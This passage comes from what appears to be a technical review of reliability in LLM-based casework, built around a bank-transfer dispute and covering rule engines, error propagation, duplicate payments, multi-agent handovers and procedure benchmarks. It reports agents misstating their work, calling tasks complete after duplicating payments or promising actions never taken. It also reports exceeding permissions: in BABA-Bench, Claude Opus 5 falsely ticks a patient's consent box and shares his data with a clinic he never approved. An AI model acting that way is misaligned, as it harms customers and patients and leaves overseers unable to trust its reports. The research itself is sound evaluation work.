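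Formal proof has a similar limit. In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns a policy into a precise specification, then writes a checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors, but it cannot show that the specification matches the policy, a problem Sergot and colleagues identified forty years ago.

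Comparing several translations of a rule into code helps reviewers see where to look. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) took nine model-written versions of ten EU provisions, used a solver to find cases that two versions would decide differently, and turned some of these into concrete scenarios that a lawyer could judge. Several disagreements matched real controversies in legal commentary. Versions with a similar structure sometimes decided cases differently, so reading the code side by side would have missed some disagreements.

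Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share a mistake. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a model wrote four programs for one question comparing Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar. One program assumed a figure of at least 1,000,000 for Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, while another used 16 and 1. All four state as an assumption that Khan's figure is higher, so the solver's answer only repeats that assumption.

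### When the facts are wrong

Even a rule engine with flawless rules can produce a wrong decision if it receives wrong facts. Suppose the engine uses six facts and the model extracts each correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so the engine receives at least one wrong fact in roughly 167 of every 1,000 cases. To get all six right in 99% of cases, the model would have to extract each one correctly about 99.8% of the time.

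Real errors probably aren't independent, because a bad telephone line can spoil several facts in the same call. All six facts would be right in 97% of cases if errors always occurred together, and in 82% if they never did, so assuming independence is close to the worst case. Some errors are also harmless. For example, the deadline is the same whether the customer made her first deposit two years ago or three.

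A model that applies the rule text itself needs the same facts and can also misapply the rules. If it applied them correctly in 95% of the cases where it had the facts right, it would get both the facts and the rules right in about 79% of all cases. Having a perfect engine apply the rules would raise that by only four percentage points, while perfect extraction could then add up to 17 more. The easiest improvement may be to extract fewer facts. If four of the six facts come from reliable bank records and the model extracts only two from the call, the chance that all six are correct rises to 94%.

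### Cases that never reach the engine

If the model classifies the customer's dispute as an inquiry at step 1, the engine never calculates a deadline, and anyone who audits the engine's log will find nothing wrong. A case can also bypass the engine if the program lets the model answer from memory during an outage, or if an employee can post a credit directly. Changes elsewhere in the software can disconnect a rule without anyone noticing, which is one way hospital decision-support rules malfunction.

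The bank can guard against some of these failures with ordinary code. The function that posts credits can reject any request that lacks an engine result for that case, and a daily check can compare the number of disputes received with the number of deadlines calculated. Neither measure catches a dispute misclassified as an inquiry, so employees also need to review a sample of the inquiries.

### Letting the model apply the rules

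The alternative to a rule engine is putting the rules in the prompt. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach when a model judges cases against written criteria. Simpson and colleagues tested it on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". They wrote 225 scenarios: 99 on two requirements for UK citizenship, 68 on an invented law for spacecraft crews, and 58 on invented insurance wording modelled on real construction policies. The models received the full text of the rules and the facts in labelled fields, so the test measured only how well they applied the rules.

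Under the spacecraft law, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. The requirement therefore poses no obstacle if

*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

is true, where *A* means having the hours and licence, *B* being 60 or over, *C* an orbital mission, and *D* having 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through *D*. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected that applicant in all three runs, apparently because they tied the exemption for experience to age. GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time.

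In March 2026, the leading models made no errors on the citizenship rules, but Opus 4.6 got only 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In each of the other seven, it rejected an eligible applicant. The researchers reran each of those seven scenarios ten times and got no correct answers in 70 attempts. These failures were therefore not random, and taking the majority answer from several runs would not have prevented them. The reruns don't measure how common such failures are, because they covered only scenarios the model had already failed.

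A more explicit prompt, with instructions to evaluate each exemption independently and a warning about chains of exceptions, reduced the model's accuracy from 90% to 65%. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 ineligible applicants. This result comes from a single prompt, and GPT-5.4 still scored 99% with it. Even so, an institution that edits a prompt to fix one complaint should rerun all its tests, including those for cases that worked before.

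When the researchers repeated the spacecraft test in April with the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right. On the insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 to 74 of 74 on an enlarged set. Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft law, which could easily be chance. The providers had announced no new versions, but Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models had changed. This is plausible given how stable the earlier failures were, though they could not inspect the models to confirm it. They have also corrected their test software and withdrawn an earlier finding that they could not reproduce. Whatever the cause, a bank that had approved the model on its March score would have been relying on a result that no longer applied to the service it was using.

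The engine scored 225 out of 225, but its developers had encoded the same rules that defined the correct answers. The score therefore shows that the engine executed those rules consistently, not that the rules were right. Nobody with insurance expertise had validated the insurance scenarios. On a harder set of 20 insurance cases, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score at low reasoning effort. At its default setting, without extended reasoning, it missed one case, as did Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 missed two.

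The more informative comparison uses nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions that Simpson and colleagues did not write. Here the model Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from the text, and the engine applied the rules. The other systems received the rule text with a few worked examples and answered each question directly.

| System | Correct answers out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 extracting facts for the engine | 900 (94.8%) |
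| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4's score reflects the prompt more than the model. On one task it rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed the worked examples. The engine's lead over the two Claude models was widest on three tasks that the researchers had chosen because the rules combined several conditions. Across the three, it led Sonnet by 21 percentage points and Opus by 8. On one of them, about hearsay evidence, the engine got 45 of 47 right, against 35 for Sonnet alone. On six tasks chosen at random, its lead over the Claude models was not statistically significant.

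The engine also got 49 cases wrong, 46 of them in the randomly chosen tasks. The rule in those tasks usually has only one condition, so the model's reading of the text effectively decides the answer, and the engine can do little to correct a misreading. Because Aethis has a commercial interest in the comparison, an independent replication with current models would be valuable.

### Words such as "reasonable"

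The strongest reasons to use a rule engine are still that its decisions are repeatable and can be inspected. Its rules can also help people check decisions made without the engine. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes encoding California's food-assistance rules to test whether the explanations counties send applicants legally support the counties' decisions.

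These advantages shrink when the law uses open terms. The British Nationality Act requires "good character" without defining it, so Sergot and colleagues had their program return qualified answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think code suits only rules that spell out exactly what to do, and that a person should decide wherever the law calls for judgement. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that model-written rules came close to human-written ones overall, but that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

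Bae's German data show how much such a term can matter. Hospitals there must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to stay entitled to offer them, but the decision also depends on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64% over four years, as the rules for applying that standard changed. A program that only compared the count with the threshold would have missed this change.

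A sentence in a law can also be ambiguous without containing a vague word. The Korean decree does not make clear whether companies that kept their old status until March 2018 could then claim a further three-year grace period. Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. Of the 189 disclosures where the two readings give different results, 130 fit the stricter reading and 59 fit the more generous one. Whoever writes the code has to choose one reading, and the engine then applies it to every company without indicating that lawyers might disagree.

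A model can at least attempt these questions. It can weigh a caller's remark that her son had her phone against the rest of what she says, but it may weigh the same remark differently in the next call. Adding a rule engine doesn't solve this inconsistency if the model still fills in a "reasonable basis" field with yes or no. The engine then treats that judgement as fact, and the log records an exact calculation based on it.

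For consequential actions, an employee should make that judgement and record the reasons, while the model gathers the evidence and the engine calculates what follows from the judgement. Sometimes the institution can avoid the judgement. For example, Regulation E permits but does not require the $50 deduction from the provisional credit, so the bank can credit the full $1,800 and leave "reasonable basis" out of the automated decision.

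## How do errors spread from one step to the next?

Suppose a workflow has ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time, with independent errors. All ten steps succeed in about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰). If a check after every step catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the share of cases without errors rises to about 96%. A second, equally good check that fails independently of the first would raise it to about 99%. By this arithmetic, an institution can build a reliable system from mediocre parts if it adds enough checks.

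One wrong fact can pass several checks when each check only compares values that depend on that fact. Suppose again that the model dates the customer's report from her second call, on 1 June, so the rule engine returns 15 June instead of 11 June. The model puts 15 June in the letter, and the output check confirms that the letter matches the engine's result. The employee who approves the case sees 15 June in the summary, the log and the letter, so that check passes too.

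If a wrong premise like this enters 5% of cases and no later check can detect it, the system can get at most 95% of cases right, however many checks the bank adds. With the ten checked steps above, it would get about 91% right.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, study how errors spread in self-driving cars. They call an error primary if it arises within a stage and propagated if bad input from an earlier stage triggers it. For example, a noisy camera image may cause the vehicle-detection software to miss a car. They warn that a reliability model that ignores propagation can underestimate the risk of system failure. Downstream errors are also not labelled as primary or propagated, so a bank that counts incorrect letters might spend months improving the drafting step when the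 fault lies in fact extraction.

Errors that cluster in the same cases do not necessarily increase the total number of errors. The greater danger is that a check tends to fail in the same cases as the step it is meant to check.

### Checking with a second model

A common safeguard is to have a second model review the first one's work, but this helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong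 answer as correct if it had made the same mistake itself.

Later models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score. Multiple-choice questions give every model the same tempting wrong answers, so models may agree on errors less often when they write freely.

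A second model can still catch slips such as a missing field, but catching a wrong premise requires different evidence. In the transfer case, ordinary code could search the telephone log for every call from the customer in the past 60 days and flag any made before the date in the file. This search would catch the error above, but a second model that reads only the 1 June transcript probably would not.

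### When a model builds on its own mistakes

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an early mistake damages later tool calls. A call counted as correct if the model chose the right tool and supplied the right values. The researchers invented chains of up to eight calls in which each result determined the next tool and its input. They tested every step both with a correct history and with the history the model had produced.

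In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made 57% of its calls correctly when the call history was correct, but 18% when it had to continue from its own earlier calls. Another small model fell from 48% to 15%, so both lost nearly 70% of their accuracy. Three stronger models made few errors or none, and one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, made 298 calls in a row from its own history without a mistake. The tasks were too easy to show how the stronger models would cope after an error.

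The size of the loss depends partly on the scoring. Calls made after an error had almost no chance of matching the answer key, because the correct values came from formulas the model could not see, and none of the 869 such calls counted as correct. When Noorain and colleagues gave credit for continuing correctly from the wrong value, earlier errors reduced the two small models' accuracy by about 15% and 32%, with wide uncertainty. Most of the loss therefore came from carrying a wrong value forward, and a smaller part from handling the next step worse. The strict score matters more to the bank's customer, who would get a wrong deadline from a wrong date even if the later calculation were correct.

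*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that models make more errors when their own past errors are in the input. Telling a model to verify its work did not fully remove the effect. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, but later steps in casework can rarely do without earlier information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering, although longer reasoning cannot recover a date that the model never received.

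A tool call that looks valid can still do harm. The receiving software usually rejects a call that is missing a required field, and the model or program can try again. But the software may carry out a call in which the model enters $18,000 instead of $1,800, or closes a dispute instead of updating it. The bank can reduce this risk by having the model supply fewer values. The program already has the account number and the disputed amount, so it can insert both itself.

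### Information lost at handovers

Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that investigates, one that drafts and one that reviews. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an early taxonomy of their failures. Six experts studied about 150 records of runs and identified 14 types of failure. A model then used these types to label 1,642 runs from seven systems.

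In one run, an agent with access to a phone service had the required login name format but did not pass it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong format, so the task failed. But withheld information accounted for less than 1% of the failures, and lost context for about 3%. Agents much more often repeated finished steps (16%), took an action that did not match their stated reasoning (13%) or failed to detect that the task was complete (12%). Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks together accounted for 17%.

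Many of the systems had a reviewing agent, but its checks were often superficial. In one case, the reviewer confirmed that a chess program compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal raised that system's task success by 15.6%. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on programming and mathematics, so its percentages are a poor guide to a bank's system today. The types of failure are more likely to still apply, because several stem from how people divided the work.

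*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system with the same weakness. Later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents that criticised one another's work dropped a correct minority view. Adding agents can therefore increase the number of handovers without adding independent judgement.

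Adding agents may not improve results. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) compared automatically designed multi-agent systems with a single model that answered several times and kept its most common answer. The single model consistently did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The comparison does not cover systems that people design around a real division of duties, but an institution should have a specific reason for each extra agent.

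To lose fewer facts at handovers, the program can keep the important ones in a structured record instead of passing a summary from step to step. The record would list each fact's value, its source and when someone last checked it. In the transfer case, the record could hold both call dates, so the drafting step could not lose the first one by shortening the transcript.

### A payment made twice

If the bank's program sends the ledger a request to post an $1,800 credit and gets no reply, it cannot determine whether the request or the reply was lost. If the ledger had already posted the credit, a retry gives the customer $3,600. Retrying is a sensible response to many errors, but *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that it duplicates the action when only the reply was lost.

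Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li introduced faults and counted duplicate actions using a complete record of what each service had done. When a request succeeded but the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once checked whether the action had gone through before trying again, and created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. Weaker models created duplicates in 18%.

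Checking the ledger before retrying fails if the first request is still on its way. The ledger shows no credit, so the model sends a second request, and then the first one arrives. The leading models created duplicates in 56% of runs here. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem without a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Until it arrives, a delayed request looks exactly like a lost one, so a system that always retries lost requests will also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

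Banks and payment companies already use idempotency keys, unique labels attached to requests, to prevent duplicates. If the ledger receives two requests with the same key, it carries out only the first and returns the original result for the second. When Li made keys available for every action, agents used them in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. The bank can avoid this by having the program create the key from the case number and the type of action before the first attempt.

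Li caused the faults in these runs, so the rates don't show how often real payments are duplicated. They do suggest that a better model won't fix every fault, and that the bank can't rely on the agent to report one. Agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Comparing the ledger with the list of approved credits each day would be a better way to find duplicates.

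### What 150 incidents looked like

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 reports of failures in systems that combine models with other components. Of these, 97 came from public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 types, grouped by where the failure began.

| Where the failure began | Share of incidents | Example |
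|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25% | An index no longer matches the searches run on it |
| Generation | 21% | A model invents content when it receives irrelevant passages |
| Tools | 19% | A service responds slowly or changes its data format |
| Orchestration | 19% | A step repeats without end |
| Integration | 16% | Two components encode the same text differently |

In 51% of incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while its health checks passed. Staff took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. With that delay, a bank that handles 100 disputes a day would process about 420 cases before detecting the failure. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, but the program still converted queries with the old one. The search returned mostly irrelevant passages, and the language model wrote fluent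 answers from them for nine days until a user complained. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests multi-agent systems, likewise found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal.

The problem may be worse than Paul and Nandy found, because they included only incidents that had a documented cause and had affected users or alerted staff. This excluded silent failures that nobody discovered.

Failures in ordinary software also spread. When one tool responded slowly, the orchestrator kept each request open while it waited, using up memory that other requests needed. In eight of ten such incidents, the whole system's throughput fell by 60% to 80% within minutes. For the bank, one slow address lookup could hold up every dispute while the legal deadlines kept running. In another incident, a tool returned a badly formed reply and the program kept retrying, which cost $2,400 over a weekend. Either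 a limit on attempts or a rule against retrying permanent errors would have stopped it.

A changed data format can be harder to notice. Suppose an update to the bank's telephone system reverses the day and month, so that 1 June arrives as 06/01 instead of 01/06. The program reads this as 6 January, which is a valid date and would pass a format check. Comparing it with the date of the transfer would reveal the error, because the customer cannot have reported the transfer months before it took place.

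### Stopping the spread

Paul and Nandy also tested ways to contain failures. They built a six-component system and deliberately caused each of the 23 types of failure in it. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each protective measure.

| Measure | How it works | Result in the test system |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after repeated errors and returns a prepared fallback | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 |
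| Quality gate | Tests the relevance or consistency of output between steps | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own share of memory and connections | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |
| Meaning check | Tests whether a well-formed value makes sense | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks |
| Strict data formats | Rejects data of the wrong type | Prevented 92% of integration failures |

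The average time to recover was 28.7 minutes in a system with only basic monitoring and 8.4 minutes with three or more measures in place. The basic system lacked even retries with increasing delays, which many companies already use, so a well-run institution would probably gain less. The company reports came from only a few organisations, and a single test system cannot represent the range of systems in banks and hospitals. Paul and Nandy acknowledge these limits and present the figures as indicative.

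The researchers also knew in advance which faults they would cause. Their quality gates tested whether the retrieved passages resembled the question and whether the answer agreed with those passages. An answer drawn from a superseded policy can pass both tests, so the 73% figure is weak evidence about errors from an outdated source.

The fallback behind a circuit breaker should be designed as carefully as the normal route. If the rule engine stops responding, having a model estimate the deadline from memory would keep the system running but hide the failure. For a disputed transfer, the fallback should send the case to an employee's queue that shows how much time remains before the deadline.

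Public workflow designs contain few such protections. Of the 6,003 n8n templates that Tang and colleagues studied, 1,829 (30%) had some error handling, but only 684 (11%) had any clearly related to a model's output. In 1,592 (27%), the model's output could reach an outside service with no detected check or person in between. Only 167 (3%) required a person's approval before an outside action. The most common error settings made the workflow continue after an error or try again, and settings that stopped it were rare. Continuing can pass an incomplete result to the next step, and trying again can repeat a payment.

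One template that Tang and colleagues examined in detail handles invoices more carefully. A model extracts the supplier and amounts, then ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Unclear cases go to a person to decide. Yet none of the automatic checks compares the extracted amount with the original invoice, so a plausible misreading of a new invoice could still pass them.

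### Who should control the order

If the order of steps exists only in a model's instructions, the model can skip a mandatory step or report that a check has passed before running it. Qi and colleagues want known procedures written in code, and argue that the usual alternatives don't fully prevent these errors. A required output format makes the model's next request well formed, but the request can still be for the wrong step. If the model writes a plan first but leaves out a step, the system will follow the incomplete plan.

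Their desktop benchmark result was already weak support, and it covers only the three domains their system targets. The argument for writing known procedures in code depends little on this result, because a coded step runs in every case. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the lack of a predefined workflow may explain why one of the systems they studied often ended tasks too early.

Fixing the order of the steps in code does not stop a wrong fact from passing from one step to the next. It also repeats any mistake in the design. If a programmer requires the customer's approval before an investigation can start, the bank breaks the regulation every time a customer fails to respond, whereas a model choosing the order itself might not make the same mistake each time.

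The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Suppose the customer also says that she has lost her card and does not recognise two other payments. A program designed for one disputed transfer per call may record only the first. A model that chose the steps itself could open three disputes and block the card without anyone having planned for that combination. To handle that combination in code, the bank must write and test another branch, and no team will foresee every call. The program therefore needs a way to pass cases that don't fit to an employee. That adds work, and the model still has to recognise that a case doesn't fit.

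A compromise is to let the model choose whatever order suits the case, but make every consequential function reject calls until the required steps are complete, just as the credit function rejects requests without an engine result. This prevents the model from acting too early, but it cannot make the model take a step it has skipped. If the model never opens the investigation, it never calls a function that could reject the call. The program therefore needs its own timer, which starts when the customer reports the transfer and alerts an employee if the investigation has not begun.

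For the disputed transfer, the bank should put the legal duties, calculations and payments in code, because it knows their order in advance. It can give the model more freedom to gather evidence, because the best next question depends on the last answer. The bank should still limit the number of steps and block access to the payment function. An engineer investigating an unfamiliar pump fault may need a much longer and less predictable search, which a fixed sequence could hinder. Even then, the program can control when the search ends and someone changes a setting on the pump.

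## Can a correct result hide a breach of procedure?

A wrong deadline or a duplicate payment appears in the bank's records, where someone may eventually find it, but a notice that the system never gave may leave no trace there.

Regulated work contains many steps of this kind. Disclosures tell customers about a right or duty while they can still act on it. Consent determines whether an institution may act for a person or share her records. It has to come first, because asking a patient after releasing her file does not protect her. Authority checks establish that a caller may give instructions on an account. Sometimes the right result is to refuse the request. In *FraudBench* (2026), for example, the caller is a fraudster, and the agent can succeed by declining or by passing the case to someone else.

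### Two calls that leave the same record

If a bank requires a customer to confirm a spoken report in writing, Regulation E obliges it to tell her so and give her the address when she makes the report. Suppose the bank in the transfer case has this policy. In one version of the call, the agent finds the $1,800 transfer, tells the customer that her written confirmation must arrive by 15 June, gives her the address and drafts the dispute. She approves the draft and the program files it. The other version is the same, except that the agent doesn't tell her about the written confirmation or give her the address.

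Both calls leave the same entry in the database, with the same transfer, amount and reason, so a test that checks only the database passes both. But in the second version the customer sends no letter, because she doesn't know that the bank requires one. On 15 June, the rule engine withholds the provisional credit because no confirmation has arrived. Its list of facts doesn't include whether anyone told her to send one.

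According to the CFPB's commentary, the bank need not give provisional credit if the letter arrives late because the customer sent it to the wrong address. But if the bank doesn't require written confirmation, the second call breaks no rule, so a test of procedure has to take the bank's own policy into account.

### What CXBench found

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) open *CXBENCH* with this notice as an example. They call a run a false-pass if it reaches the right result but breaks a required procedure. Their benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six fields. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another model, GPT-5.4-mini, and uses tools to read records, check conditions, issue notices and prepare a draft. Once the customer confirms the draft, the surrounding program submits it.

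The researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulatory materials and merged duplicates to make 53 rule cards. Each card links a provision to the conditions under which it applies, the behaviour it requires and the evidence a record of the run should contain. The card for the written-confirmation notice requires the agent to give the information before it asks the customer to approve the draft. The regulation doesn't mention drafts, so this order is a practical substitute for its timing requirement.

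Code compares the final business record with the expected result. It also checks procedure by verifying the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted fields match the confirmed ones. A judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then checks the run against a list of points that need interpretation, such as whether the agent made misleading promises. A run that fails any item, however minor, fails on procedure.

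Seven models attempted every task, giving 840 runs. They reached the right result in 582 runs (69.3% of all runs), but only 116 of these (13.8%) also followed procedure. The other 466 (55.5%) were false-passes, so four out of five apparent successes broke at least one rule.

| Field (140 runs each) | Right result | Right result and procedure | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% | 88.6% |
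| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% | 62.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Health care | 13.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |

In banking, 132 of 140 runs reached the right result, but only eight of those followed procedure. A test that checked only results would have made these agents look nearly ready for use. In health care, the same test would have exposed most of the failures, because only 19 runs reached the right result, and three of those followed procedure. Such a low rate of right results across seven models may be due to the tasks or the result checker as much as to the agents.

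Scoring models on whether they follow procedure also changes which one looks best. DeepSeek-V4-flash and GLM-5.1 both reached the right result in 77.5% of runs, but DeepSeek-V4-flash passed both checks in 13.3% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 21.7%. With 120 runs per model, many of the gaps between models could be due to chance, and only six of the 21 comparisons were statistically significant.

### Not every breach is a breach of law

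In one insurance task, GPT-5.4-mini submitted the correct request for a total-loss review, with the customer's approval, but it had never checked whether the caller had authority to report the claim. It had also given the required notices with a first draft, then corrected the draft without properly carrying the notices over. The missing authority check could matter a great deal, but the error with the notices might have made no difference to the customer.

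Some of the benchmark's rules come from institutions' working practices. One requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority, an order the cited regulations don't explicitly set. Of the false-passes, 47 broke this rule. The 55.5% is therefore the share of runs that broke the benchmark's rules despite a correct result. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how often the agents broke the law.

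An institution that builds its own test should report legal duties separately from house rules, and serious breaches separately from trivial ones. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows why with a run in which an agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights. The paper's checking tool flagged the agent for remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a ban on subjective comments, and for not confirming that the cancellations had gone through. The second fault is more serious, but the tool had taken that requirement from a plan it generated itself.

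### Does it matter who submits?

Yu and colleagues also report results for GPT-5.4 in a mode that gives the agent the submission tools. The share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, or from 25 runs to one. Most of the fall comes from the scoring, because the grader still penalised direct submission, which is how this mode is meant to work. Without the checks specific to submission, 22 runs passed (18.3%). The remaining gap of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance, so these results are not strong evidence for withholding the submission tools from the agent.

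The corrected figure doesn't show that direct submission is harmless either. The researchers removed the ban on it, but they also removed the checks for the errors that the control is supposed to prevent, which are submitting a draft the customer hasn't confirmed and submitting a version that differs from the draft. When they removed only the ban, nine runs passed. The other 13 passed only when they also removed the remaining submission checks, so some of them may have involved a real failure to get confirmation.

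Yu and colleagues state that they scored the same 120 recorded runs under both conditions, without rerunning the agent or the customer. If so, the comparison measures a change in scoring and cannot show how an agent behaves once it has the power to submit. Yet the share of runs with the right result also differed, at 64.2% and 67.5%, and rescoring the same final records should not change that share. The case for requiring approval before submission therefore needs better evidence.

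### How far to trust the figure

The judging model was the only part of the grader to reject 329 of the 466 false-passes, so most of the count depends on its judgment. The fixed checks caught the other 137, or 24% of the runs with the right result. An expert in software engineering reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The judge passed ten runs that the expert failed, and failed four that the expert passed. On this sample, the judge was more often too lenient than too strict, so correcting its errors would probably not lower the false-pass rate. But the sample is weak support for any precise correction, because the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge.

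They also had GPT-6 Astra judge 720 of the runs. The share that passed both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, so the result doesn't depend on which of these two judges is used. But both judges come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

A misread regulation would be harder to detect, because both judges would apply the same faulty checklist. Three senior software engineers reviewed the mapping from regulations to tests, and people from industry reviewed the rules, but the benchmark has had no independent legal validation. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

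The simulated customers are another weakness, because they approve a draft if its fields match the facts they hold. A real caller might approve a draft without reading it, or might ask whether she needs to send anything, which could prompt the missing notice.

The agents were not the strongest models of autumn 2026 either, and GPT-6 Astra was only a judge. The weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, but excluding it raises the share that passed both checks to only 15.7%.

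### Other tests of procedure

Before CXBench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) scored customer-service agents in *τ-bench* mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. They acknowledged that an agent could pass even if it processed a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent in each run followed policy, described it accurately and did what it said it had done. Among runs that τ-bench counted as successes, the share with a violation ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action the customer had agreed to, then never took it. They checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They also found that the simulated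 customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the SOPBench benchmark, also writes every rule as code, so it doesn't need a model to judge the results. To pass, an agent must take no forbidden action, make every required check before acting and leave the database in the correct state. Requiring the checks catches an agent that skips one and guesses correctly. GPT-4o passed 65% of the banking tasks and 74% of the health-care tasks, while o1 passed 92% in health care. Both models are now old. Code can confirm that an agent checked a balance before a transfer, but it is much less able to tell whether an explanation misled the customer.

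### Stronger models and consent

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides newer evidence from health care. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulations of 47 real cases of patient advocacy, such as getting a walker for a patient with two insurers. Code checks each action for permission, evidence and prohibited conduct as the agent takes it. Of the 921 runs that reached every required result, 254 (28%) broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 reached every required result most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but only 52.5% of its runs did so without a breach.

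The 28% is far below CXBench's 80%. But BABA-Bench does not grade 134 conduct rules because they require judgement, and CXBench's fixed checks alone give 24%. The tests use different models and rules, so the similarity between 28% and 24% may be a coincidence. Still, much of the gap between 28% and 80% may come from what each grader checked.

Most of the permission failures concerned consent. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let Claude Opus 5 contact his primary care office. Without asking him, the agent ticked a box on the consent form stating that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it. It then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent he had given for the primary care office. In all 16 runs that reached the required results, the agent made the same false entry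 on the form.

When the same model completed the same case both with and without a breach, the run with the breach took six more steps on average, so the agents were not saving effort. Agents that opened the guidance on consent still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that did not. When a model missed a permission in a case, it did so in at least two of its three attempts 68% of the time. Because the failures tend to recur, running the agent again is a poor remedy, but a modest number of tests can reveal which permissions it misses.

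Giving two of the models a verified sequence of steps made a much larger difference. The share of runs with the right results and no breach rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. This supports writing known procedures in code, but each sequence was specific to its case, and an institution will have sequences only for cases it has foreseen. The cases also came from a single platform. Vasudevan and colleagues have no human baseline, so their figures can't be used to tell whether agents follow procedure less reliably than staff.

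For the transfer dispute, the program can give the written-confirmation notice itself during the call and log the exact words and time. If the notice fails, the program should go ahead with the dispute and alert an employee while the customer is still on the line. A consent field that holds only "yes" would have allowed the wheelchair clinic booking, so the program should store what the person agreed to, for which recipient and until when, and compare each disclosure with that record before sending anything.

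## What has happened in finance, and what do supervisors ask for?

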